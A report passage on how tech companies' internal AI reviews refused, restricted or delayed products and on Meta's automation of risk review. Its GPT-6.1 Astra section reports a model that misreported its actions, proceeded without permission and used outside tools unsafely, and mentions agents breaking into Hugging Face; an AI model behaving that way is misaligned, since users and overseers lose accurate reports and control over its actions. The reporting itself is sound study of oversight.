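It is unclear whether the board still exists, as the 2026 testimony concerned events from years before. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets rules for deployment decisions and oversight that Microsoft could apply with or without a joint board. Neither company appears to have said publicly whether a trial as small as the one in India would now need prior approval.

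## Products refused, restricted or delayed after internal review

Reviewers have stopped or changed products at Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI. Most accounts of these decisions come from the companies, which can choose their most flattering examples. A refusal is also weak evidence that a review made a difference if the product was illegal, worked badly or had no buyers, so each case needs to be checked for other causes.

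Reuters collected the best early examples in September 2021, when the heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM described previously unreported vetoes. Claims Journal also ran the article, as *Money, Mimicry and Mind Control* (2021).

### Google Cloud's refusal to score borrowers

In September 2020, a financial services company approached Google Cloud about using AI to judge whether people were creditworthy. Google Cloud already had clients such as HSBC and Deutsche Bank, and it wanted a foothold in credit scoring because it thought the market could become worth billions of dollars a year.

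The deal review committee, which staff called Lemonaid, refused the project in October. It concluded that the system would have to learn from past data and might repeat discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups. Tracy Pizzo Frey, a committee member and Google Cloud's managing director for responsible AI, said the vote was unanimous. Reuters describes a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, whereas Google has described a deal committee of four senior executives. The committee's size may have changed between the two accounts.

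Lemonaid had already rejected three similar proposals over the previous year, including one from a credit card company. This time it also decided to skip all deals related to creditworthiness until it could resolve its concerns. Pizzo Frey and her counterpart in sales had both been eager for a broader ruling, which helps a sales team avoid spending weeks negotiating deals that would be rejected.

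The review was probably the main cause of the refusal. Low demand can't explain it, since four potential customers had come forward in little more than a year. Legal risk is a more serious alternative. The United States has banned discrimination in lending since the 1970s, and in November 2019 New York's financial regulator began investigating complaints that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits. But these risks had not stopped other companies from selling credit-scoring software, and the European Commission did not propose its AI Act, which treats credit scoring as high-risk, until six months after the vote. Google gave up a real business opportunity, although the value of the contract is not public.

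Despite the refusal, Lemonaid told the sales team that Google Cloud hoped to develop credit applications someday, once research into unfair bias had advanced enough.

### Software that infers emotions

Google's executive council, the ATRC, decided in 2020 to hold back new services that read emotions. Jen Gennai said one reason was that people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings.

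Google Cloud had since 2015 sold a tool that sorted photos of people by four expressions: joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. Google Cloud's product committee, Iced Tea, blocked 13 planned additions, including embarrassment and contentment. In 2021 it also put the original tool under review. One option was to replace the tool with software that would describe a frown or a smile without interpreting it.

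Google probably lost little by blocking the additions. It gave up some possible improvements but kept selling the existing tool, and no customer had yet built anything that depended on the 13 new labels.

Microsoft went further and removed features that customers were already using. In June 2022 it announced that its Face service would stop inferring people's emotional states, gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and makeup. It closed these features to new customers immediately and let existing customers use them until 30 June 2023. Microsoft made an exception for Seeing AI, its app that describes the surroundings to blind people.

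In its 2022 account of the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft mentioned privacy, the lack of scientific agreement on how to define emotions, and doubts about whether the inferences held across regions and groups. The last two are technical weaknesses as much as ethical objections. Microsoft and Google had sold emotion-recognition features for years, so these weaknesses had evidently not driven customers away.

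Public criticism also played a part, especially for the gender feature. *Gender Shades* found that Microsoft's software misclassified the gender of 20.8% of darker-skinned women. Microsoft announced large improvements in accuracy a few months later, in 2018, but still withdrew the feature in 2022, so its objection must have gone beyond the original error rates. Microsoft credits both internal and external experts, but nothing public shows how much each group contributed.

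### Microsoft's limits on synthetic voices

Microsoft developed software that could reproduce a person's voice from a short sample. Like the text-to-speech system that Google reviewed, it could help people with impaired speech but could also enable impersonation. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, told Reuters that the Sensitive Uses panel debated the product for more than two years and consulted the company's president, Brad Smith.

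The panel approved the full release of Custom Neural Voice in February 2021 with conditions. Microsoft must verify that the person whose voice a customer wants to copy has consented, and a team that includes employees trained in the company's responsible-AI policy must approve each purchase.

Google had been stricter and decided not to open-source such models. Microsoft's conditions still deal directly with the main danger, because an impostor usually couldn't get the victim's consent, but they also slow every sale. The two years of debate may have delayed customers less than it seems, since the phrase "fully released" suggests that some had access earlier.

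The review is the most plausible cause of these limits, since no US federal law required a speaker's consent and there was obvious demand for custom voices. Microsoft might have added some safeguards anyway, because worry about deepfakes was widespread by 2021, but that worry alone would not explain why its own specialists spent so long on the question.

### Refusals to supply face recognition

Google announced in December 2018 that Google Cloud would not offer general-purpose face recognition until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions". Cloud's product reviewers had proposed withholding it, and the ATRC had agreed. The decision left the market to competitors, including Amazon and Microsoft.

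The review's effect is hard to separate from that of the criticism companies faced that year. In July, the American Civil Liberties Union had reported that Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police photographs. Google employees had protested against a military contract for analysing drone footage, and the company had decided not to renew it. Google's reviewers may well have made the decisive argument, but executives already knew that launching such a product could damage the company's reputation.

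Microsoft sold face recognition but refused some customers. Microsoft president Brad Smith told a conference at Stanford University in April 2019 that the company had turned down a California police agency, Reuters reported. The agency wanted to use the software in officers' cars and body cameras to scan the face of anyone they stopped. Smith said the software would have led officers to hold innocent women and minorities for questioning more often, because its training data were mostly pictures of white men.

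Microsoft later presented the case as an early Sensitive Use review. California did not ban face recognition in police body cameras until October 2019, so that law could not have forced the decision. Smith's objection was about errors, so technical weakness was central. The evidence is limited because Smith did not name the agency and told the story while campaigning for regulation of face recognition. He also said that Microsoft had agreed to supply the software to a US prison, where it expected better performance because the setting was more limited. Microsoft was judging each use separately, and it continued to offer the product after losing the contract.

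In 2022, Microsoft introduced a limited-access policy under which customers who want to identify people with its Face service must apply and explain the intended use. Microsoft can refuse. Existing customers had a year to obtain approval. Simpler functions, such as detecting whether a photo is blurred or someone is wearing glasses, remained open to everyone. The policy still relies on customers to describe their plans honestly.

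Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, IBM turned down a client that wanted customised face-recognition technology to spot fevers and face coverings. Christina Montgomery, who co-chaired IBM's AI Ethics Board, said the board's roughly 20 department leaders declined because manual checks would be enough and would intrude less on people's privacy. Reuters adds that IBM announced its withdrawal from face recognition six months later, but the announcement came in June 2020, so the gap was probably shorter. This refusal probably cost the company the least, since IBM soon gave up the whole product line.

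### What became of the early decisions

None of these decisions seems to have been completely reversed, but several companies later sold a narrower version of what they had held back.

| Decision | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Google does not sell general-purpose face recognition (2018) | In 2019 it offered approved media companies a tool that recognises celebrities |
| Microsoft refuses a California police agency (announced in 2019) | In June 2020 it stopped sales to all US police departments until there was a national law |
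| Google blocks new emotion categories (2020–2021) | Its developer documentation still listed the four original expressions in 2025 |
| Google Cloud stops credit-scoring deals (2020) | It does not appear to have announced an end to the policy |
| Microsoft restricts synthetic voices (2021) | It added a product that needs only a short recording, and kept the consent and approval rules |
| Microsoft retires face-analysis features (2022) | It does not appear to have restored them for general use |

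Microsoft's 2020 announcement about the police owed a lot to public pressure. It came within days of similar announcements from IBM and Amazon, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. The earlier refusal in California is better evidence of what Microsoft would do without such pressure.

With its celebrity tool, Google moved from a ban to a restricted product without abandoning its original objection. A film archive that searches for well-known actors does not pose the same danger as a stranger who identifies people on the street. But a company that keeps approving narrow exceptions can end up with something close to the general product it had banned.

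### Delays at OpenAI in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has delayed several releases in the past two years, citing safety as a reason. The first was an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* explains that outsiders can run such a model on their own computers. OpenAI cannot withdraw the model after releasing it.

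OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) records the July 2025 delay, which OpenAI said would allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. OpenAI had already postponed the release once, citing an unexpected research result. It released the models, called gpt-oss, on 5 August, so the "indefinite" delay lasted less than four weeks and did OpenAI little harm. OpenAI had good reason to take the time because it could not recall the models once they were released, but the delay is not evidence that reviewers found a serious fault.

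Commercial reasons are more visible in OpenAI's March 2026 decision to indefinitely halt ChatGPT's "adult mode", a planned feature for sexually explicit conversations. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, reports that the company wanted long-term research on how intimate chats with AI affect people. The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) reports that the feature's age checks made too many mistakes and that advisers had warned it could become a "suicide coach".

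OpenAI was also dropping consumer projects that it saw as distractions, and both investors and staff had objected to this one. Poor age checks were a good reason to wait, because they could let children in. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch to fix them. Its decision to stop work with no new date suggests that it cancelled the product partly because its strategy had changed, and not only because of the warnings.

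In the summer of 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model. The company told Axios that, after internal tests, it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical cyber capabilities (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical threshold. With suitable tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days. OpenAI kept the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities restricted to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as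 GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

The tests determined which abilities OpenAI restricted, but the company was also under strong outside pressure. Its agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that OpenAI had paused much of its model development for two weeks because of the incident. Members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

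Companies also faced commercial pressure not to delay products. Anthropic insisted in August that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down, and both it and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's new controls were expected to make customers wait longer for its most capable agents, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

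### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the model it had launched that month. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the decision to safety concerns researchers raised during internal testing. OpenAI had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The decision is the leading recent example of a company holding back a flagship model because of alignment tests, which measure how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it.

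Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the fullest explanation. She told The Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was more deceptive and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

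Each fault makes the other more dangerous. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix one error, and the agent also changes a database she hadn't mentioned. She can undo the change if the agent reports it, but if it tells her it fixed only the error, she may not find out until customers complain.

Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which implies that OpenAI had a standard to test it against. In her published statements, she did not say what the bar was or how far the model fell short. Outsiders therefore have a clear reason from a named official, which they lack for most refusals, but no results they can check.

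The test results were probably the main reason OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. As Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the same outside pressure had not kept OpenAI from releasing GPT-6 Astra earlier in September or two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation. As far as outsiders can tell, GPT-6.1 differed from those models in its poor results. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had accessed US and Australian government websites in unintended ways, but the press reports do not establish that GPT-6.1 was involved.

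Weak capabilities probably don't explain the cancellation, because GPT-6.1 was better than earlier OpenAI models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Commercial self-interest is harder to rule out, because businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. A company with no interest in ethics might therefore have cancelled the release too. The tests were still valuable, because without them OpenAI might have discovered the problem through its customers.

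OpenAI cancelled an upgrade it had planned to launch within days or weeks, and the news came a day before its annual developer conference (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). But customers still had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, so OpenAI could wait more easily than Google could with Bard.

OpenAI never announced a new date for GPT-6.1 and said it would work on the safety of future models instead. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after the cancellation, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026), so for customers the cancellation was much like a short delay. That release alone does not prove that OpenAI fixed both faults, since the company could have changed the standard. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

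Jain explained the decision, but it is not clear who made it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe risks such as cyberattacks. Under it, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI may or may not have used this procedure for the alignment tests.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. OpenAI's own rules support his concern. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company wrote that it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's leaders could therefore respond to a rival's launch by approving a model they would otherwise have held back.

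## Meta's move from human to automated risk review

Since 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has automated much of its risk review. A settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires it to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch. Meta therefore has less freedom to change its review procedures than Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which can mostly do so whenever they like.

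### The privacy review in the FTC settlement

In July 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 privacy order. The FTC (2019) alleged that the company had deceived users about who could obtain their data, for instance by letting outside apps collect information about a user's friends. The company also accepted a new order requiring 20 years of outside assessments.

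The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) contains the final rules. Before Meta introduces a new or modified product, service or practice, it must assess the risks to users' data, the safeguards, and whether it informs users properly. It must also record the decision, such as approval, approval with conditions or rejection. For products that pose a material risk, including those directed at minors, Meta must write a longer report that lists any known safeguards it decided against and explains why.

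Each quarter, Meta must send these reports to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and to an outside assessor, and the FTC can ask for copies. Zuckerberg personally certifies that the company is complying and risks civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. The assessor may not rely primarily on managers' claims and regularly meets a committee of independent directors without managers present. Under similar rules, an outside assessor could at least have asked which version of the Bard review reached Google's executives.

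The legal duty is narrower than Meta's own "privacy and integrity reviews". Meta uses "integrity" to cover issues such as violent content and the spread of falsehoods, while in the order it means protecting data from unauthorised destruction, corruption or falsification. A feature that handled personal data properly could therefore satisfy the order even if it helped dangerous rumours spread.

The order's section on the privacy programme also doesn't require a person to carry out the review. The FTC mentioned both manual reviews and automated scans in its rules on monitoring outside app developers, but specified neither for reviews of Meta's products. It also told Meta to adjust the programme in light of more efficient technology. Meta therefore has room to automate, though the FTC could object if an automated review failed to assess the risks.

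### The plan to automate up to 90% of assessments

People used to carry out almost all of Meta's privacy and integrity reviews, and updates could not reach billions of users without their approval. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, published by NPR, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. They had obtained internal documents describing the new process.

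A product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases gets an "instant decision" that lists the areas of risk and the requirements the team must meet. The team itself makes the last check before launch, verifying that it has met those requirements.

Some projects would still get a human review, for example if they involved new risks or the team wanted more advice. According to the documents, the product team would decide whether to have one. Meta was also considering automated reviews in sensitive areas such as AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Decisions about products and user data in the European Union would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland.

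Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts". Meta judged its product teams partly on how quickly they launched products. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-checking that missed significant risks. He thought automation could make reviews more efficient but would lower their quality if Meta took it too far. A former executive, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, expected more launches with "less rigorous scrutiny and opposition".

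EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* relays a report by The Information that privacy teams might lose authority over decisions to delay launches. If they did, the change matters more than who reads the questionnaire, because a privacy reviewer who found a problem would have to persuade the product team to wait.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It also said that it audited automated decisions on projects that no person had assessed.

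Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, went further at an online event held by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, where he accused NPR of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" and said "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said staff write rules in advance for decisions they would make anyway, such as those about deleting data, and software applies the rules. Any issue that the system flags or that no rule covers goes to a person.

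Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, so his main disagreement with NPR's account is over who brings in a human reviewer. According to the documents, the product team makes that choice, but Sherman described the system making it. His version is safer, because a team with a launch date has little reason to ask for a slower review. But the claim that AI makes no risk decisions is hard to accept for a project that nobody outside the team examines before launch, because the software has decided which rules apply, whoever wrote them.

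### What Meta had put into effect by late 2026

A current employee told NPR that Meta was already introducing the new process in April and May 2025. In October, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025), citing The New York Times, puts the number at more than 100 and says most of those affected reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff in writing that "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did", according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*. A spokesperson confirmed the cuts and said Meta "routinely makes organizational changes".

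In March 2026, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) reported that Meta was expanding its Privacy Review into a Risk Review that also covers safety and security. AI fills in documents, lists the requirements for a product, and looks for problems in proposals and in code that engineers are still writing. In most cases AI does the "first pass", and experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact cases. Meta wants manual work to be "the fallback — not the default".

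The main part of the plan is therefore in effect, but it is unclear whether Meta reached 90%. Protti does not say what share of products launch without an independent person reading the case. His statement that experts are "double checking for accuracy" could mean that they check every case before launch or a sample afterwards. A sample seems more likely, given the number of cases. Meta's *Privacy progress update* gives an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month.

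Senior experts still decide on products that existing requirements don't cover, including some AI features. Staff then turn each decision into a requirement the system can reuse. Google's executive council similarly made its decision on text-to-speech models a company-wide policy. This method saves time, but an early mistake can affect every later product the requirement covers.

### What automated reviews can catch and miss

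Automation makes the most sense for small, frequent changes. If Meta must delete a certain kind of data within a fixed period, software can apply that rule the same way to all 1,800 cases in a month. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, told NPR that a company needs more AI to review products quickly and well, but that people must keep checks on those systems.

A fault in Messenger Kids, Meta's messaging app for children under 13, shows what a manual review can miss. Meta had promised that children could communicate only with contacts their parents had approved. According to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause*, from June 2018 to July 2019 the Android version did not check, when a child started a group chat, whether the other members were approved to talk to each other. A reviewer reading a written description of the app would have found the correct rule, but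 an automated scan of the code might have spotted the fault.

An automated review is less useful when no question on the form covers the harm. Suppose a team builds a feature that suggests new friends to people whose phones are often in the same place. The app already collects locations, so the team truthfully answers that it will collect no new data. The feature could still reveal one patient of an addiction clinic to another. An experienced reviewer might have noticed this risk, but she might also have missed it if she had thirty more forms to read.

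Software that fills in the form from the code could make it harder for a team to describe its product too favourably. But a busy engineer may approve the answers without reading them. Microsoft's automatic routing of reviews has the same weakness.

Audits of the automated decisions are a sensible precaution, but a small sample would miss rare failures. Suppose that 90% of Meta's 21,600 yearly cases, or 19,440, get no human review, and that the software overlooks a serious risk in one of every 200. That would mean about 97 faulty approvals a year. If auditors checked 1% of the cases at random, they would look at 194 and expect to find one of the 97. The chance that they would find none is

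0.995^194 ≈ 0.38

or more than a third. The auditors also need to recognise the fault when they see it. If they only check whether the software applied the rules correctly, the friend-suggestion feature would pass the audit too.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, opposes the change more broadly. The group's *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) argues that AI is unsuited to assessing risks. This objection is stronger against a model that has to judge a new product itself than against software that applies a deletion deadline written by a person.

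### The chatbot rules that staff had approved

In August 2025, Reuters published an investigation of Meta's internal chatbot rules. Global News also ran it, as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The rules, called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", were more than 200 pages long and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots.

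Under these rules, a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". It could also produce false medical information and help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples involving children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said such conversations should never have been allowed. The company removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Stone said Meta's policies banned sexualised role play between adults and minors, but admitted the company had enforced them inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had pointed out, and declined to provide the new version of the document.

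The people who approved the standards may not all have read the passages about children. In a 200-page document, a lawyer might easily have read only the sections on legal advice. But a slip by one writer doesn't convincingly explain the passages, because the standards also barred chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Somebody had thought about where to draw the line and had put it in the wrong place. The passages may well have contradicted another Meta policy, as Stone said, in which case the people who approved them overlooked or accepted the conflict.

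The right departments had reviewed and approved the standards, and no reviewer is known to have objected. A complete record of approvals would have reassured an auditor who checked only that the review had taken place.

Meta's own staff had approved the rules, so the case does not support a simple return to manual reviews. It does show a danger in automating the next step, which is testing chatbots against those rules. Software would have accepted romantic conversations with children every time, whereas a human tester might have questioned the rule.

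### Legal developments

After the Reuters report, US senator Ed Markey wrote to Meta, repeating his 2023 call for it to keep minors away from its chatbots. He emphasised that the chief ethicist had reportedly approved the standards.

The FTC had been trying to tighten its order on Meta since 2023. The outside assessor, the consultancy Protiviti, had reported in 2021 that the foundations of Meta's privacy programme were in place but it needed "substantial additional work". The FTC proposed to stop Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme fully complied and had no material gaps. This would have let an outsider delay Meta's launches, which most internal reviewers cannot do. The FTC redacted its detailed findings on the privacy reviews, and the assessor's report came out years before Meta automated those reviews.

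In *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023), Meta objected that it had completely overhauled its approach since 2019 and would have invested more than $5 billion in its privacy programme by the end of 2023. It also went to court to stop the FTC from reopening the order. A judge dismissed the challenge, but an appeals court overturned the dismissal. In April 2026 the government asked the lower court to reject Meta's renewed attempt, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026).

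In August 2026, Meta settled with nearly every US state and territory in a case separate from the questions about the chatbot standards. Deese (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*, puts the settlement at up to $17.1 billion. Smalley (2026), in *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections*, reports that the states had accused Meta of hiding findings that Facebook and Instagram were addictive, and of collecting data from children under 13.

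Meta agreed to limit users under 18 to two hours a day on its apps and to block them between midnight and 6 a.m. An automated review could enforce such rules well, because software can easily test whether a teenager's account opens at 1 a.m. It would be harder to automate the judgment of whether a chatbot has become too affectionate with a lonely 14-year-old.

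## What interviews with practitioners show about why reviews succeed or fail

Meta expects automation to leave its experts more time for new and difficult cases. Whether experts can change the outcome of such cases depends on conditions inside a company, such as who has to listen to them and when. Companies rarely describe these conditions, so researchers have interviewed employees.

### Four studies from 2019 to 2023

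*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) studies "ethics owners", employees responsible for ethics across several divisions of a company. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes writing a fairness checklist with the kind of people who would have to use it. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) examines what helps and hinders responsible-AI work. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports how ethics staff say they get product teams to act on their advice.

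| Study | Participants | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California | Interviews, added to earlier and ongoing fieldwork |
| Madaio and colleagues | 48 practitioners at 12 technology companies | 14 interviews and 27 design workshops |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 practitioners at 19 organisations, 21 of them based in the US | Interviews in late 2019, then a conference workshop with 13 small groups |
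| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies | Interviews, and about 40 hours at industry and academic events in 2022 |

Several of the researchers have worked at these companies. Andrew Smart of Google, who co-wrote the 2023 study, had earlier co-written SMACTR. The checklist study's four authors all worked at Microsoft, the lead author as a summer intern. Rumman Chowdhury, one of Rakova's co-authors, later ran Twitter's ethics team. Their experience probably helped them ask good questions, but it also means that some of the evidence about reviews comes from people who design them.

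### Launch targets and late reviews

Product teams work towards numerical targets that usually favour a launch. An ethics owner told Metcalf and colleagues that technology companies reward employees for revenue, launches and the time users spend on a product. When ethics owners met, they nearly always discussed how to include some measure of ethics in annual staff appraisals. In the checklist study, a participant whose competitors released something new every week said, "I get paid to go fast."

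A manager in this position may like the reviewers and agree with them. Suppose she has promised to launch by the end of June and a fairness test would take three weeks. Skipping the test would help her meet a target that her boss will see, while any harm the test prevented wouldn't appear in any metric.

Ali and colleagues interviewed a former intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. The burden of proof fell entirely on the people who wanted caution, so his team had to show that the platform's harms would cost the company more than slowing the platform down would. He never saw evidence that strong, partly because the company's data systems were not built to produce it, and without it the company carried on as before.

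Measuring ethics directly creates a different problem. When ethics staff introduced engineers to software that compares a model's performance between groups, the engineers asked whether they had to reach 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them. Participants in the checklist study feared that if a company did set a number, teams would find ways to reach it without making the product fairer. Madaio and colleagues therefore left thresholds out of their checklist and asked each team to define its own criteria. That makes the checklist harder to game, but it lets a team choose a standard that its product already meets.

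Ethics staff described good experiences when product teams consulted them at the idea stage. But product teams often came to them after training the model, when acting on even a sensible suggestion meant rushing to meet the deadline. One ethics worker said the usual reply was "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Rismani and colleagues had identified a similar danger in theory, that a responsible-AI team might send its requirements too late.

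Optional reviews may fail without anyone objecting to them, because some teams don't know they can ask for one. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at big technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. Six acquaintances are a tiny sample, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### Reviewers who have to persuade

Most ethics staff in the 2023 study found product teams friendly but lacked the authority to make them do anything. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics staff if an ethical issue got in the way of a launch. They relied on tact instead. One worked out who had the most influence on a team and made sure that person attended the meeting. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make a better product.

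Presenting ethical problems as quality problems works well when the fault also annoys customers, as with a camera that fails to recognise some faces, but badly when the product does what paying customers want and harms someone else. For example, an advertiser may be happy with a system that shows expensive loans to people in financial trouble.

Persuasion also produces uneven results, because ethics workers put more effort into teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on those that didn't. The least interested teams could therefore end up with the least scrutiny. The work often falls outside anyone's job description. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) found that practitioners took on extra "bridging" roles, such as explaining abstract ideas about fairness to colleagues in other jobs. Even formal auditors struggle to get their recommendations adopted. Ali and colleagues cite a survey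 in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

Frequent reorganisations make this worse. The former intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects his predecessors had tried. A reviewer who has spent a year earning a manager's trust loses most of that influence when the manager moves, but if her authority comes from a written rule, the next manager has to follow it too.

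Speaking up can also hurt a reviewer's career. One participant in the checklist study said that, without an official moment to raise concerns, you had to be the "annoying squeaky wheel". Another had watched senior staff tell a room of junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about their careers, which is hard advice to follow. Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people, 11 of whom did responsible-AI work as volunteers outside their official jobs. Volunteers had trouble getting credit for this work in their appraisals.

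An ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that he left a company partly because he expected to be the one who had to tell a team to cancel a launch, with nothing to protect him. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who often felt most obliged to speak up, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Such fears can distort a review without leaving a trace, and the same danger arose at Google around the time of Bard's release.

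### Documents completed as a formality

A company can follow its review procedure without learning anything from it. Metcalf and colleagues illustrate this danger with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. NASA's engineers and managers followed their risk procedures conscientiously, but over time those procedures let them treat repeated signs of a fault as normal. Technology companies may be more vulnerable, because NASA at least had a clear idea of which losses it could not tolerate.

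Airlines had a similar problem with checklists. Pilots skipped items or combined several when they thought another check already covered them, and sometimes missed a critical step. After several crashes in the 1980s, researchers concluded that the problem went deeper than the lists themselves. Manufacturers had often written the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to how their own crews worked.

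Participants in the checklist study expected the same of AI. One recalled that people who had ticked off a security checklist believed their software was safe when it wasn't. Another said that companies reward product managers for looking as if they have done the right thing. Madaio and colleagues tried to make their items hard to tick without thinking, for instance by asking teams to discuss what different groups would gain and lose from a product. A team in a hurry could still answer with two bland sentences, so a better test of a form is how often filling it in leads a team to change something.

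### What gives a review more influence

Support from senior leaders helps, but a statement alone is not enough. At one company, the chief technology officer said that staff should think about ethics. A participant in the checklist study called the effect "magic" because someone in authority had finally asked for the work. But the participant still couldn't make a thousand colleagues do it and had to hope that other leaders would. Ethics staff also wanted time and money, for example to replace a faulty data set, and the authority to require changes before a launch. One product manager suggested sending a vice-president a quarterly list that rated each manager red, yellow or green on fairness, which would add ethics to the measures managers already worry about.

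The best example of a mandatory checkpoint comes from accessibility, the work of making products usable by disabled people. A participant told Madaio and colleagues that "for a while teams wouldn't block shipping and now they definitely block shipping" over accessibility problems. A clear checklist let one person ask for a review without seeming difficult. The same approach may work less well for vaguer harms. Accessibility is easier to check than fairness because a tester can see whether a screen reader can read a button.

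A small minority of participants in the 2023 study worked at companies with compulsory impact assessments, where a committee had to approve any "sensitive use". They mostly liked the system and thought it caught problems that untrained colleagues would miss. Microsoft also uses the term "sensitive use", but Ali and colleagues kept the companies anonymous.

Several groups in the workshop run by Rakova and colleagues called for people at many levels, from ordinary employees to outside board members, to have the right to veto an AI system. They wanted this veto to override all other considerations. People who objected to a system would no longer have to rely on persuasion, but one mistaken person could stop a useful product, such as a medical tool that is imperfect but better than what hospitals have. The participants were already interested in responsible AI and were discussing an imaginary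 company, so the proposal remains untested.

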